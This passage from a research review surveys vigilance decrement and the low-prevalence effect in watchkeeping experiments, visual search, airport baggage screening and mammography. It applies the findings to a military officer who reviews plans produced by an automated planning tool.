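To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named common objects. For a second group, some named creatures without four legs, which led to false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups when it was calculated over all the words. When the researchers calculated it using only the targets and the creatures without four legs, the fall disappeared, but the criterion still rose.

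Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that this critique had serious theoretical and methodological faults. Klein and Feltmate agree that it overlooks large parts of the literature, and note that its title limits the claim to "modern" tasks. But they accept that some measured losses are artefacts. One popular measure of sensitivity, A′, is particularly unreliable. Simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles (2021) show that it falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays constant.

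Observers may also stop paying attention for a while. During these lapses they report nothing, so both hits and false alarms fall, and researchers using the standard formulas can mistake the lapses for greater caution combined with poorer sensitivity. Researchers can separate the three explanations by varying the strength of the signal and plotting the share of signals reported at each strength. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve flatter, while a stricter criterion shifts it towards stronger signals. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because inattentive observers miss even obvious signals.

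McCarley and Yamani (2021) fitted such curves to early and late performance and found good evidence for all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied the method to a large data set in which A′ had fallen significantly, and found that an increase in lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, two of whom worked on that reanalysis, later studies using this method have found robust evidence only for more lapses and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate still consider it unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity for every kind of watch. The stricter criterion has the firmest support, since it appears in the early experiments, the critics' work and the newer analyses.

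### Tired, bored or no longer expecting anything

According to one family of theories, these changes occur because watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025) describes the underlying idea as overload, meaning that performance drops because the task is stressful and demanding. Observers' own reports support this. They rate the mental workload of watchkeeping higher than that of mental arithmetic, and higher still at a faster pace. In one experiment, self-reported fatigue rose by 120% over a 40-minute watch.

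Other psychologists blame underload, arguing that the task gives people so little to do that they respond mindlessly or their thoughts wander. If so, a busier display should help, and sometimes it does. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although the observers missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison gave people three displays to watch instead of one, the decline began with the first signal. Neither overload nor underload explains both results.

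In 2015, Thomson, Besner and Smilek proposed a compromise in which the supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose the ability to keep it on the task, and more of it goes to mind wandering. This would explain why a watch can be both exhausting and boring. It also fits Mackworth's telephone call, because a few words of encouragement could hardly restore depleted resources but might well return attention to the task.

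A rising criterion suggests that expectation is another cause. Observers may start a session thinking that targets are more common than they are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Craig found strong support for this in a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies. The effect of experience can also outlast a session, since people who train with frequent targets later do better than people who train with rare ones, whatever the rate in the test. But expectation can't fully explain the decline, because Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour rest, which shouldn't have made them forget how rare the targets were.

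Each theory mainly predicts a change in a different measure. If people run out of the resources they need to tell signals apart, d′ should fall. If their minds wander, lapses should increase, and if they learn to expect fewer targets, *c* should rise. The match between theories and measures is only approximate, because a tired observer may also grow more cautious or stop looking. Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that no single theory would cover all the results, and Klein and Feltmate agree. In September 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*, by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, still treated the cause of the decline as a central problem for the field.

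### Breaks, rotation and feedback

The remedies are better established than the theories, though published accounts usually describe their effects in words, such as "full recovery", and seldom give effect sizes. Jenkins (1958) found that a 30-second break every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in both detection and speed. McCormack (1958) found that response times improved more after longer breaks.

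Johnson and McMenemy studied American soldiers during three hours of simulated sentry duty. Over time, the soldiers became slower to detect pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops, and their mood shifted from vigour to fatigue. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

Mackworth's schedule of half an hour on and half an hour off would let two people relieve each other all day. Moving people between different duties is less reliable. Krulewitz and colleagues found that people who switched from a slow stream of events to a fast one did considerably worse than people who had worked at the fast pace throughout. Performance can also drop when the workload falls. Gluckman (1990) found that people who went from monitoring two tasks to monitoring one did worse just after the change than those who had monitored one throughout. An officer who has just left a quiet or overloaded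 desk may therefore need time to settle before reviewing plans.

Adding a second observer has improved detection in some cases, made no difference in others, and worsened it in at least one experiment. In a study by Klinger, a companion improved an observer's performance only if the companion could see how well the observer was doing.

In Mackworth's experiments, feedback ("knowledge of results") could reduce or even eliminate the decline in detection. It also helps during training. A headquarters can rarely give such feedback, but planted errors, which Yin and colleagues propose as a basis for pay, could supply it.

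Extensive practice can remove the decline. Fisk and Schneider (1981) trained people over several hundred trials until they could spot the targets almost without effort, and their detection then held steady through the session. This effect will probably be hard to reproduce with bad plans, which have no fixed pattern to learn.

### From a moving pointer to a written plan

Most of these experiments use brief signals at a forced pace, and Broadbent's 1971 survey of the evidence suggests that this matters a great deal. He concluded that detections don't decline at all when signals stay in view. That is encouraging for the officer, but a plan stays on the screen only until the officer approves it. An officer who overlooks an error and approves the plan stops looking for it, whereas an observer who overlooks a lasting signal can still notice it a minute later.

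Plans also arrive slowly by laboratory standards. An officer might spend two minutes on each plan, whereas Parasuraman's experiment presented 15 or 30 sounds a minute and Mackworth's clock made 60 movements a minute. Broadbent linked losses of sensitivity mainly to fast tasks. At a slow pace, he expected the criterion to rise while sensitivity stayed the same. Late in a shift, an officer may therefore recognise what is wrong with a plan as well as before but need stronger grounds to reject it. If the headquarters pushes the officer to clear plans in seconds, the faster experiments become more relevant.

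The rise in the criterion is the finding most likely to carry over to plan review, because it concerns how willing a person is to object, not how well they see. Search experiments, which leave the target in view and let the observer set the pace, test whether rarity alone has this effect. Lapses of attention should also carry over, but in a milder form because the officer can reread a paragraph. However, the officer has to notice that their mind wandered without any sign of it on the page.

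It is less certain whether Parasuraman's point about memory applies. An officer often judges a plan against information that is not on the screen, such as the rules of engagement or last week's list of protected sites. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recommends displays that put the standard next to the thing being judged. For plan review, that would mean showing the protected sites on the same map as the targets. Given the 2018 result, this may do little to slow the decline over a shift, but it could still help the officer catch errors throughout the shift.

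The half-hour limit from the clock test is the finding least likely to transfer to plan review, because detection can start to decline within minutes on a demanding task and barely declined over hours on Adams's crowded displays. Records from airports and from long sessions of approving AI agents' actions come from work more like the officer's. A headquarters that wants to set a shift length would do best to measure how its own reviewers' detection changes over time.

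## Laboratory search experiments: detection of rare targets

In a search experiment, the picture usually stays in view until the observer answers, so the observer decides how long to look. This is closer to the officer's work than Mackworth's clock test was. Experimenters can also change how rare the targets are while keeping the rest of the task much the same. People still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one.

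### From tools in baggage to hazards on the road

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's 2005 experiment imitated baggage screening. Observers looked for tools against a noisy background, and 50%, 10% or 1% of the pictures contained one, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023). Observers missed 7% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). In 1,000 pictures, that would mean 35 misses among 500 tools at 50% prevalence and three misses among ten tools at 1%. Observers miss fewer targets in total when targets are rare, but they are about four times as likely to miss each one.

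Road hazards are more varied than tools, so they resemble bad plans more closely. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained anything that would call for a response, such as an animal on the road or a car braking suddenly. Sixteen drivers saw hazards in half of the clips on one day and in 4% on another. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare, while their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity did not change significantly (d′ was 2.31 and 2.53), but the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99.

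At 4% prevalence, an observer with the same sensitivity who was trying to minimize mistakes would have set the criterion even higher, at about 1.26, and missed half of the hazards. The drivers' reluctance to report hazards would therefore be reasonable if all mistakes counted equally, but they don't on a real road.

In a later experiment, 32 other drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%. The second figure is rough, because each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session. Half of the drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events and an instruction to look for them, but this made no significant difference.

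### Wanting more evidence and giving up sooner

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that an observer in a search task decides whether there is enough evidence to call an item a target, and also when to stop searching and answer "absent". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner, and either change can cause a miss.

Eye tracking can show whether people who missed a target had looked at it. In one experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched displays of 24 letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of trials. They missed 32% of the targets. In just over half of these misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it and still answered "absent". When there was no target, they looked at only 16 or 17 of the 24 letters before giving up.

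An officer can let an error through by giving up before reaching the target list, or by reading that the plan strikes a radar station, doubting it, and demanding too much evidence before objecting. Marking the parts of the plan that the officer hasn't read may not prevent the first kind of miss. When experimenters used eye trackers to show observers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, the observers searched no more thoroughly and the low-prevalence effect was as large as before.

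People differ greatly in how soon they stop searching. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students on a letter search. Students who took longer to answer "absent" were much more accurate with rare targets (correlation 0.79). Accuracy with common targets also predicted accuracy with rare ones (0.67). A headquarters that can't wait for 10,000 real plans to measure an officer's miss rate could therefore test the officer on a short series in which half the plans are bad. The test would be only a rough guide, because a correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation between people, and it was measured on searching for letters, not reviewing plans.

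Fleck and Mitroff offered a simpler explanation in 2007. Someone who has answered "absent" many times in a row may press the same key out of habit, then realise a moment later that there was a target. When they let observers correct their answers, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Peltier and Becker report that later experimenters failed to reproduce this result, and that Mitroff later published a paper reporting the low-prevalence effect. Kosovicheva and colleagues let a group of drivers change each answer before moving on, but the drivers still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones. A short delay in which an officer can withdraw an approval would catch accidental key presses, but most misses seem to have other causes.

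### The 2026 meta-analysis

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance at a low target prevalence (1% to 30%) with that at a prevalence near 50%. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

The average shift in criterion was *g* = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment. The sign is negative because the calculation subtracts the low-prevalence criterion, which was higher, from the medium-prevalence one. The change in sensitivity was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero. Caruso and colleagues also calculated that the criterion shift in future studies should fall between −3.50 and −0.10, so almost any new search experiment should find at least a small shift towards "absent".

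The shift was 0.97 larger in studies that told observers after every trial whether they were right, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport screeners). The kind of picture and the time limit made no significant difference either. These results give no reason to think that an experienced officer would avoid the shift, though they can't prove that expertise is useless.

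Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. This can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, in which case the true average would be lower than 1.80. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the publications did not report enough data. Even so, there would have to be very many unpublished studies, with very different results, to bring the average down to zero.

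A more serious limitation for plan review is that most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. If one plan in 10,000 is bad, the prevalence the officer faces is far below this range. In the pooled studies, the criterion shift grew roughly linearly, by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that trend continued, a fall in prevalence from 1% to 0.01% would add only 0.05 to the shift. But in detection theory, the criterion that minimises mistakes is proportional to the logarithm of the odds, so it doubles between those two base rates.

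The evidence from very rare targets fits the logarithm better than the straight line. In Kosovicheva and colleagues' study, drivers had a higher criterion at 1% prevalence than at 4%. The published statistics imply a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations, whereas the straight line predicts 0.16. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between different groups of drivers. But Mitroff and Biggs, who studied targets as rare as those in critical real-world searches, also found that people miss a larger share of targets as prevalence falls further below 5%. The miss rates in most laboratory studies are therefore probably too low for an officer whose tool is nearly always right.

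### When people start calling more things bad

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to sort coloured patches into blue and purple. When blue patches became rare, people began to call ambiguous patches blue. In this effect, called prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of what counts as an example as clear examples become rarer. A reviewer who behaved this way would object to a growing share of the sound plans as the tool improved.

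Which effect appears seems to depend on feedback. Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that people widened the rare category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. Someone who keeps answering "purple" without feedback may start to wonder whether they are being too strict about blue, whereas someone who gets feedback learns that "purple" was nearly always right.

In search tasks, withholding feedback usually weakens or removes the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. Kosovicheva and colleagues tested three groups of 16 drivers:

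| Feedback after each clip | Misses at 50% prevalence | Misses at 4% prevalence | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only when the driver missed a hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The differences in the last row are not statistically significant.

Feedback probably matters because it teaches people how rare the targets are, and they can learn that in other ways. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. After the practice trials the students received no feedback, but the experimenters told them before each block what proportion of the cells would be cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells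 when that proportion was 10%, and a smaller share when it was higher.

### What feedback a plan reviewer gets

Each time an approved plan works, the officer gets much the same feedback as a participant in an experiment who is told "correct" after a decision. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers also get much of their feedback from outcomes, for example by noticing that they did not need to brake. The officer learns of a miss if an approved plan ends in disaster and someone traces the cause.

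The closest match in the table is the group that heard only about its misses, since those drivers could infer from silence that they had not missed anything. Their miss rate was 9.5 percentage points higher at low prevalence, while the increase was 21.5 points for drivers with full feedback. The officer's feedback is slower and less reliable than theirs, which may weaken its effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable increase in the criterion shift when observers received feedback only at the end of a block, although all six estimates came from one publication.

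But the officer probably knows the tool's record, and the blood-cell experiment suggests that knowing the base rate alone can raise the criterion. An officer whose plans go into action will therefore probably lean towards approval, though perhaps less than observers do in experiments with full feedback at the same base rate.

Concept change is more plausible in exercises and contingency planning, where nobody carries out most of the plans and officers may have no clear idea how many are bad. An officer who hasn't seen a dangerous plan for months might start rejecting plans for untidy timings or an unusual route. These extra rejections would fall mostly on borderline plans, so they would stop a disastrous plan only if it also looked borderline.

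### Making targets seem less rare

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including having two people search together, forcing observers to answer more slowly, and mixing common targets with the rare ones. Peltier and Becker report that only one of the seven increased detection of rare targets. In that method, observers had short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback between longer stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The benefit lasted into the next stretch of rare targets. However, false alarms also rose, which suggests that observers had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one.

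In the first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 250 ordinary trials had a target prevalence of 10% and no feedback. The experimenters scattered 50 probe trials among them, each with a target and feedback. This improved detection on the ordinary trials about as much as a single burst of extra targets did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In two later experiments with probes, the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other, again with no significant rise in false alarms.

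Eye tracking showed why the improvement was selective. Students with probes looked at about as many letters as before, but they looked first at letters that resembled the target most common in the probes. When a target was present, they failed to look at it on 12.5% of trials, compared with 17.8% without probes. When every probe contained the same target, students got no better at finding the other one. If a headquarters planted test plans whose errors were all wrongly chosen targets, its officers might therefore learn to read the target list closely but get no better at noticing a fuel shortage.

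The probes were also frequent, making up one trial in six in the first experiment and raising the overall share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. A headquarters could hardly make a sixth of its plans deliberately bad, and the experiments did not test whether one planted plan in 100 would be enough. Airports already insert fictional threats into the images screeners see, so their records provide a better test of lower rates.

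Epping and colleagues tested a related method outside the laboratory, with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images users saw had known answers, and users received feedback only on those. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged about 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, so the two error rates were much closer. As with Wolfe's bursts, raising the share of cancerous feedback images mainly changed how willing users were to say "cancerous".

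### Asking for a probability

Some DiagnosUs users gave a probability that a cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. People can express a doubt this way even when it isn't strong enough for a "yes". Epping and colleagues then corrected these probabilities using the images with known answers. If *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one, the correction is

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + β

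A positive β raises every probability, while α makes the judgements more or less extreme. Epping and colleagues fitted both numbers for each user, averaged nine users' corrected judgements of each image, and then corrected the average in the same way. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, this procedure missed about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of healthy ones. A majority vote among nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells.

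The last correction was essential because the averages were far too low before it. In one example data set, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous, but a 50% cut-off would have classified them all as healthy. Correcting only the individual judgements made things worse, with each user missing about 60% of cancerous cells.

A headquarters could ask its officers how likely each plan is to be bad, and treat an answer of 5% as a reason to look again. To correct the answers properly, it would need plans already known to be good or bad, and several officers to judge each new plan, but few headquarters have that many officers to spare.

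### Second opinions and forced choices

Adding reviewers can make misses more common if the majority decides. In the blood-cell experiment with 10% prevalence, a majority of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. This follows from the arithmetic of voting. If each of three reviewers independently catches 40% of bad plans, a majority will catch only 35% of them. If any one reviewer can stop a plan, the three will catch 78%, but they will also stop more sound plans.

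The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers who all expect sound plans will tend to miss the same bad ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites one study in which adding a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

Taylor and colleagues eliminated the low-prevalence effect by asking observers which item in the display looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. When there was a target, observers frequently chose it, but they also had to choose an item when there was no target. Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) therefore added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, and the effect came back.

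This suggests a way to review a tool that drafts plans in batches of ten. The officer could name the worst plan in each batch, and a second person could check that plan against other sources, even if the officer thought it was sound. The second person would have to check a tenth of all plans, but the officer would never have to declare a plan bad, so their reluctance to do so would matter less. However, the experiments used simple pictures, and the method would work only if a bad plan looked worse than the sound ones beside it.

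### Motivation and reward

Kunar and colleagues tried to make people more careful by telling them they were doing badly. Participants with no medical training, 20 in each group, looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, of which 4% contained one. After every block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. Compared with a control group, they missed fewer cancers (by 1.63 standard deviations) but raised more false alarms (by 1.29). Sensitivity did not change significantly.

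In a second experiment, participants also read that they were raising too many false alarms. They still raised more false alarms than the control group and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. False criticism therefore seems a poor tool for a headquarters, even without considering how the officers would react when they found out it was false.

Honest appeals had less consistent effects. Signing a pledge to search as well as possible reduced misses in a letter search by 0.79 standard deviations, but made no detectable difference with mammograms. A passage about the harm that a wrong diagnosis can do to patients reduced missed cancers by 0.87 standard deviations, without a detectable rise in false alarms. The warning that Kosovicheva and colleagues gave their drivers had no such effect, which may be because it described a weakness in human attention, while the mammogram passage described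 what was at stake for patients. But the groups were small, and each appeal had to work only for a short experiment, whereas an officer would need to keep it in mind for months.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues tested whether reward could offset rarity. Their 36 participants searched for three targets, which made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the targets that appeared. Finding one within a second earned 1, 2 or 7 points respectively, so over the whole session the rarest target was worth as many points as the most common one. Participants were still slowest to find the rarest target and missed it most often.

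Another group received 2 points for finding any of the targets. Rarity affected both speed and misses less in the group with unequal rewards than in this group, although the statistical comparison was exploratory. In earlier experiments, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that reward could restore the detection of rare targets, but Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist, reported contradictory results. The bonus that Yin and colleagues propose for finding planted errors may therefore persuade reviewers to keep reading without fully overcoming their expectation that the next plan will be sound.

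## Field studies of airport screeners and radiologists

Most people in the search experiments were students or volunteers with a little practice, and their misses harmed nobody. Airport screeners and radiologists search for rare targets for a living, and people can die when they miss one. They too miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Field studies can follow them for months at base rates below 1%, whereas a laboratory would need thousands of trials per person to study rates that low.

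### The screener's task

A screener looks at an X-ray image of each tray and either clears or rejects it. The search often takes only about six seconds, in a hall full of passengers worried about missing their flights, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). Screeners may reject a bag because they recognise a gun, or because too many objects overlap for them to rule one out. A colleague then usually searches the bag by hand, and that search is usually the only consequence of a false alarm.

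The X-ray machine colours objects by material. Most explosives appear orange, as do food and fabric, while metals appear blue. Materials in between appear green and are generally less threatening. Where two objects overlap, the colour reflects the average of their materials, so an explosive behind metal may look green. A screener can then examine the right part of the image and still see nothing suspicious.

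### How threat image projection works

Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports show them fictional ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how a common threat image projection (TIP) system does this. The system has a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats. When a passenger's bag is scanned, the software sometimes picks one of these images, chooses a position and angle for it, and merges it with the image of the bag. The software has to calculate the combined colour and brightness where the threat overlaps other objects. It also has to sharpen the edges of both images in the same way, or the threat will look pasted in.

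The screener sees what appears to be a bag with a gun in it and has to clear or reject it like any other. The system then gives the screener feedback and records the response. Airports typically calculate each screener's hit rate every six months. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose rate is too low must take remedial training and pass a test before reviewing X-ray images again.

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that fictional threats appear in about 1–4% of bags. Airports hope to use them to measure screeners' performance, train screeners through feedback, and make threats seem less rare. Only the first use has much direct support from airport records. The argument for training relies largely on studies of feedback in other kinds of work.

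The argument about rarity relies on laboratory experiments, most of which added far more targets. A rate of 1–4% may leave much of the low-prevalence effect in place, as it did for the drivers looking for road hazards. To find out, an airport could switch the system off for some screeners and compare how well the two groups detect real objects. Many countries require airports to use the system, which makes that experiment difficult.

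### What a TIP score measures

A hit rate is useful for judging screeners only if it is reasonably stable. In 2005, Hofer and Schwaninger analysed up to seven months of threat image projection (TIP) results and found reliabilities below 0.58 for cabin baggage, on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable. A screener could therefore get a poor score largely through bad luck.

Buser analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To measure reliability, she repeatedly split each screener's results at random into two halves and calculated how closely the halves agreed. With about 100 threats per screener, reliability was 0.7, which is enough to roughly separate stronger screeners from weaker ones. She recommends at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training.

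If a test of reliability *r* becomes *n* times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a new reliability of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula fitted Buser's data well, and by that formula a reliability of 0.8 would require about 170 threats. The average screener at this airport saw 345 threats in six months. If one plan in 100 were a test, an officer would need to review about 10,000 plans to see even 100 tests.

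The scores became less reliable over the four years. A reliability of 0.7 required 92 threats in the first six months and 205 in the last six. Average hit rates had risen, so screeners differed less from one another. Buser recommends replacing some of the library regularly, perhaps 10% a year, so that screeners do not memorize the images. If an airport keeps the same library, it can't easily tell whether hit rates are rising because screeners have improved or because they recognize the images.

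Screeners can also recognise some of the images as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images to be unrealistic, after a correction for how the sample was drawn. In some, the software had placed a threat so that it passed through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others looked genuine but showed something no terrorist would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. The share judged unrealistic was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

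Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot than real ones, so the average hit rate of 88% at that airport probably overstates how well its screeners would detect real threats. Screeners might also learn to look for badly merged images instead of weapons. Because the score leaves out false alarms, a screener can improve it just by rejecting more bags.

Buser compared the scores with the results of 1,194 covert tests, which used real objects, on 474 of the airport's screeners. The screeners detected 79.5% of the real objects, a lower hit rate than for fictional threats. But those with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests. Buser describes this as the first validation of TIP scores. The average screener took only two or three covert tests, so the results show a tendency across the group but are weak evidence about any one person. TIP scores therefore seem more useful for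 comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would miss.

### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, a tester tries to smuggle a prohibited item through the checkpoint. Results can be much worse than at Buser's airport. In 2015, US airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in an internal Department of Homeland Security test, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*.

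Peltier and Becker cite the figure as a miss rate for baggage screeners, but a checkpoint can also fail in other ways. A tester may carry the item under their clothes, where the person watching the baggage X-ray can't see it. Or the screener may reject the right bag, but a colleague may fail to find the weapon in it. If the screener and the colleague each succeeded 80% of the time, the checkpoint would stop only 64% of weapons hidden in bags. The tests at Buser's airport involved items in baggage, so we can't conclude from the two results that American screeners were worse at reading X-ray images.

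Testers can also hide an item where they think the screener won't notice it, whereas the TIP software places an image wherever it will merge properly. A screener may have seen a library image many times but has probably never seen the tester's bag. These differences would make covert-test results worse than TIP scores even if screeners paid the same attention to every bag.

Live Science mentions that the 2015 failures may also have happened partly because someone who has found one target is less likely to find a second in the same image. A screener who spots a bottle of water may miss the knife beside it. Experts can also miss something conspicuous because they are looking for something else. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a set of chest scans, and only four of 24 radiologists reported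 it. They were looking for small, round, white nodules, and the gorilla was large, irregular and black. An officer checking a plan's fuel and timings might similarly miss that a radar station in it belongs to the wrong country.

### Rare threats and long sessions

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested whether newly trained US security officers would show the low-prevalence effect. The officers looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-ray images (Scientific American, *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*). Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers detected threats better in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

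According to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), the officers became more willing to report a threat and better at telling threats from harmless objects. An earlier laboratory experiment with the same remedy found only the greater willingness to report. Practice may explain part of the officers' gain, since the set with many threats came after three others. The benefit may also be brief; Chen and Howe cite laboratory work in which the effect of a burst of threats faded over a few dozen trials. That many trials would take a few minutes for a screener who spends six seconds on each bag, and roughly an hour for an officer who spends two minutes on each plan.

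Buser studied the rarity of threats and time on task together. In her study, 71 professional screeners examined X-ray images for an hour on two occasions, with threats in 12.5% of the images on one occasion and 50% on the other. Hit and false alarm rates were both lower when threats were rare. The screeners knew the base rate in advance, but their criterion for reporting a threat still shifted between the first and second 20 minutes, becoming stricter when threats were rare. The blood-cell experiment had shown that being told the base rate has an effect, and experience therefore seems to add to it.

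Buser's data also bear on the standard detection formulas' assumption that the curves for harmless and dangerous items are equally wide. When she used these formulas, screeners appeared to become better at detection when threats were rare, which is implausible. A wider curve for dangerous bags would explain the result. Dangerous bags vary more in how suspicious they look, because some threats are obvious and others almost invisible. Buser estimated that the curve for harmless bags was 0.65 times as wide as the one for dangerous bags.

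Suppose bad plans varied as much, and the officer's overall sensitivity were 2 on a version of d′ that allows for unequal widths. If the officer could reject no more than 1% of sound plans, they would catch 57% of bad plans, compared with 37% if the curves were equally wide. But to catch 95% of bad plans, they would have to reject 47% of sound plans, compared with 36%. Obvious errors would be easier to catch within the 1% limit, but catching the least suspicious ones would mean rejecting even more sound plans.

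The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, after which they must take a break or do another job. An airport security expert told Buser that the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. In Buser's experiment, one group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening and the other worked for the whole hour without a break. Detection did not decline in either group, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

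Airport records suggest that screeners' pace matters more than time on task alone. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez analysed threat image projection (TIP) results from sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The hit rate fell by two percentage points during a session, but only among screeners working faster than 5.4 images a minute. Technical limits prevented them from measuring false alarms, so they couldn't tell whether sensitivity had fallen or screeners had adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a threat.

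Buser and her colleagues followed this up with a four-month study at an airport whose screeners worked in a room away from the checkpoint. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time and stop earlier if they felt tired. The records covered 1,170 sessions, about 250,000 bags and more than 6,000 fictional threats. The hit rate again fell over time only when screeners worked quickly. At every pace, screeners rejected slightly fewer bags and decided a little faster as a session went on.

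This pattern fits the rise in response criterion seen in the watchkeeping experiments. Rubinstein proposed in 2020 that baggage screeners save effort by changing how readily they respond, without becoming less able to recognise threats. But the field study may understate the decline, because screeners who felt tired could leave the task before their performance suffered. Their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, and they considered about half an hour ideal.

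Time, pace and the other measured conditions together accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in hits, while differences between screeners accounted for 9.9%. A headquarters might therefore gain more from choosing its reviewers well than from shortening their shifts. An officer who spends two minutes on a plan works far more slowly than any of these screeners, so the decline they showed at high speed is less relevant than it would be if the headquarters expected an answer every ten seconds.

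### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

A radiology study compared rare and common targets more directly. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, secretly added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. They gave the patients fictitious names. Because they spread the cases over nine months, the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%.

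Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each case was read by one of them. None reported recognising a planted case during normal work. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

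The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The radiologists in the clinic had missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The cancers were therefore visible to at least some experts who expected to find many.

By the standard formulas, the radiologists' criterion was lower in the laboratory than in the clinic (−0.28 compared with 0.16), but their d′ was higher (1.79 compared with 1.37). They may have searched the laboratory images more thoroughly, or benefited from doing nothing else for three hours.

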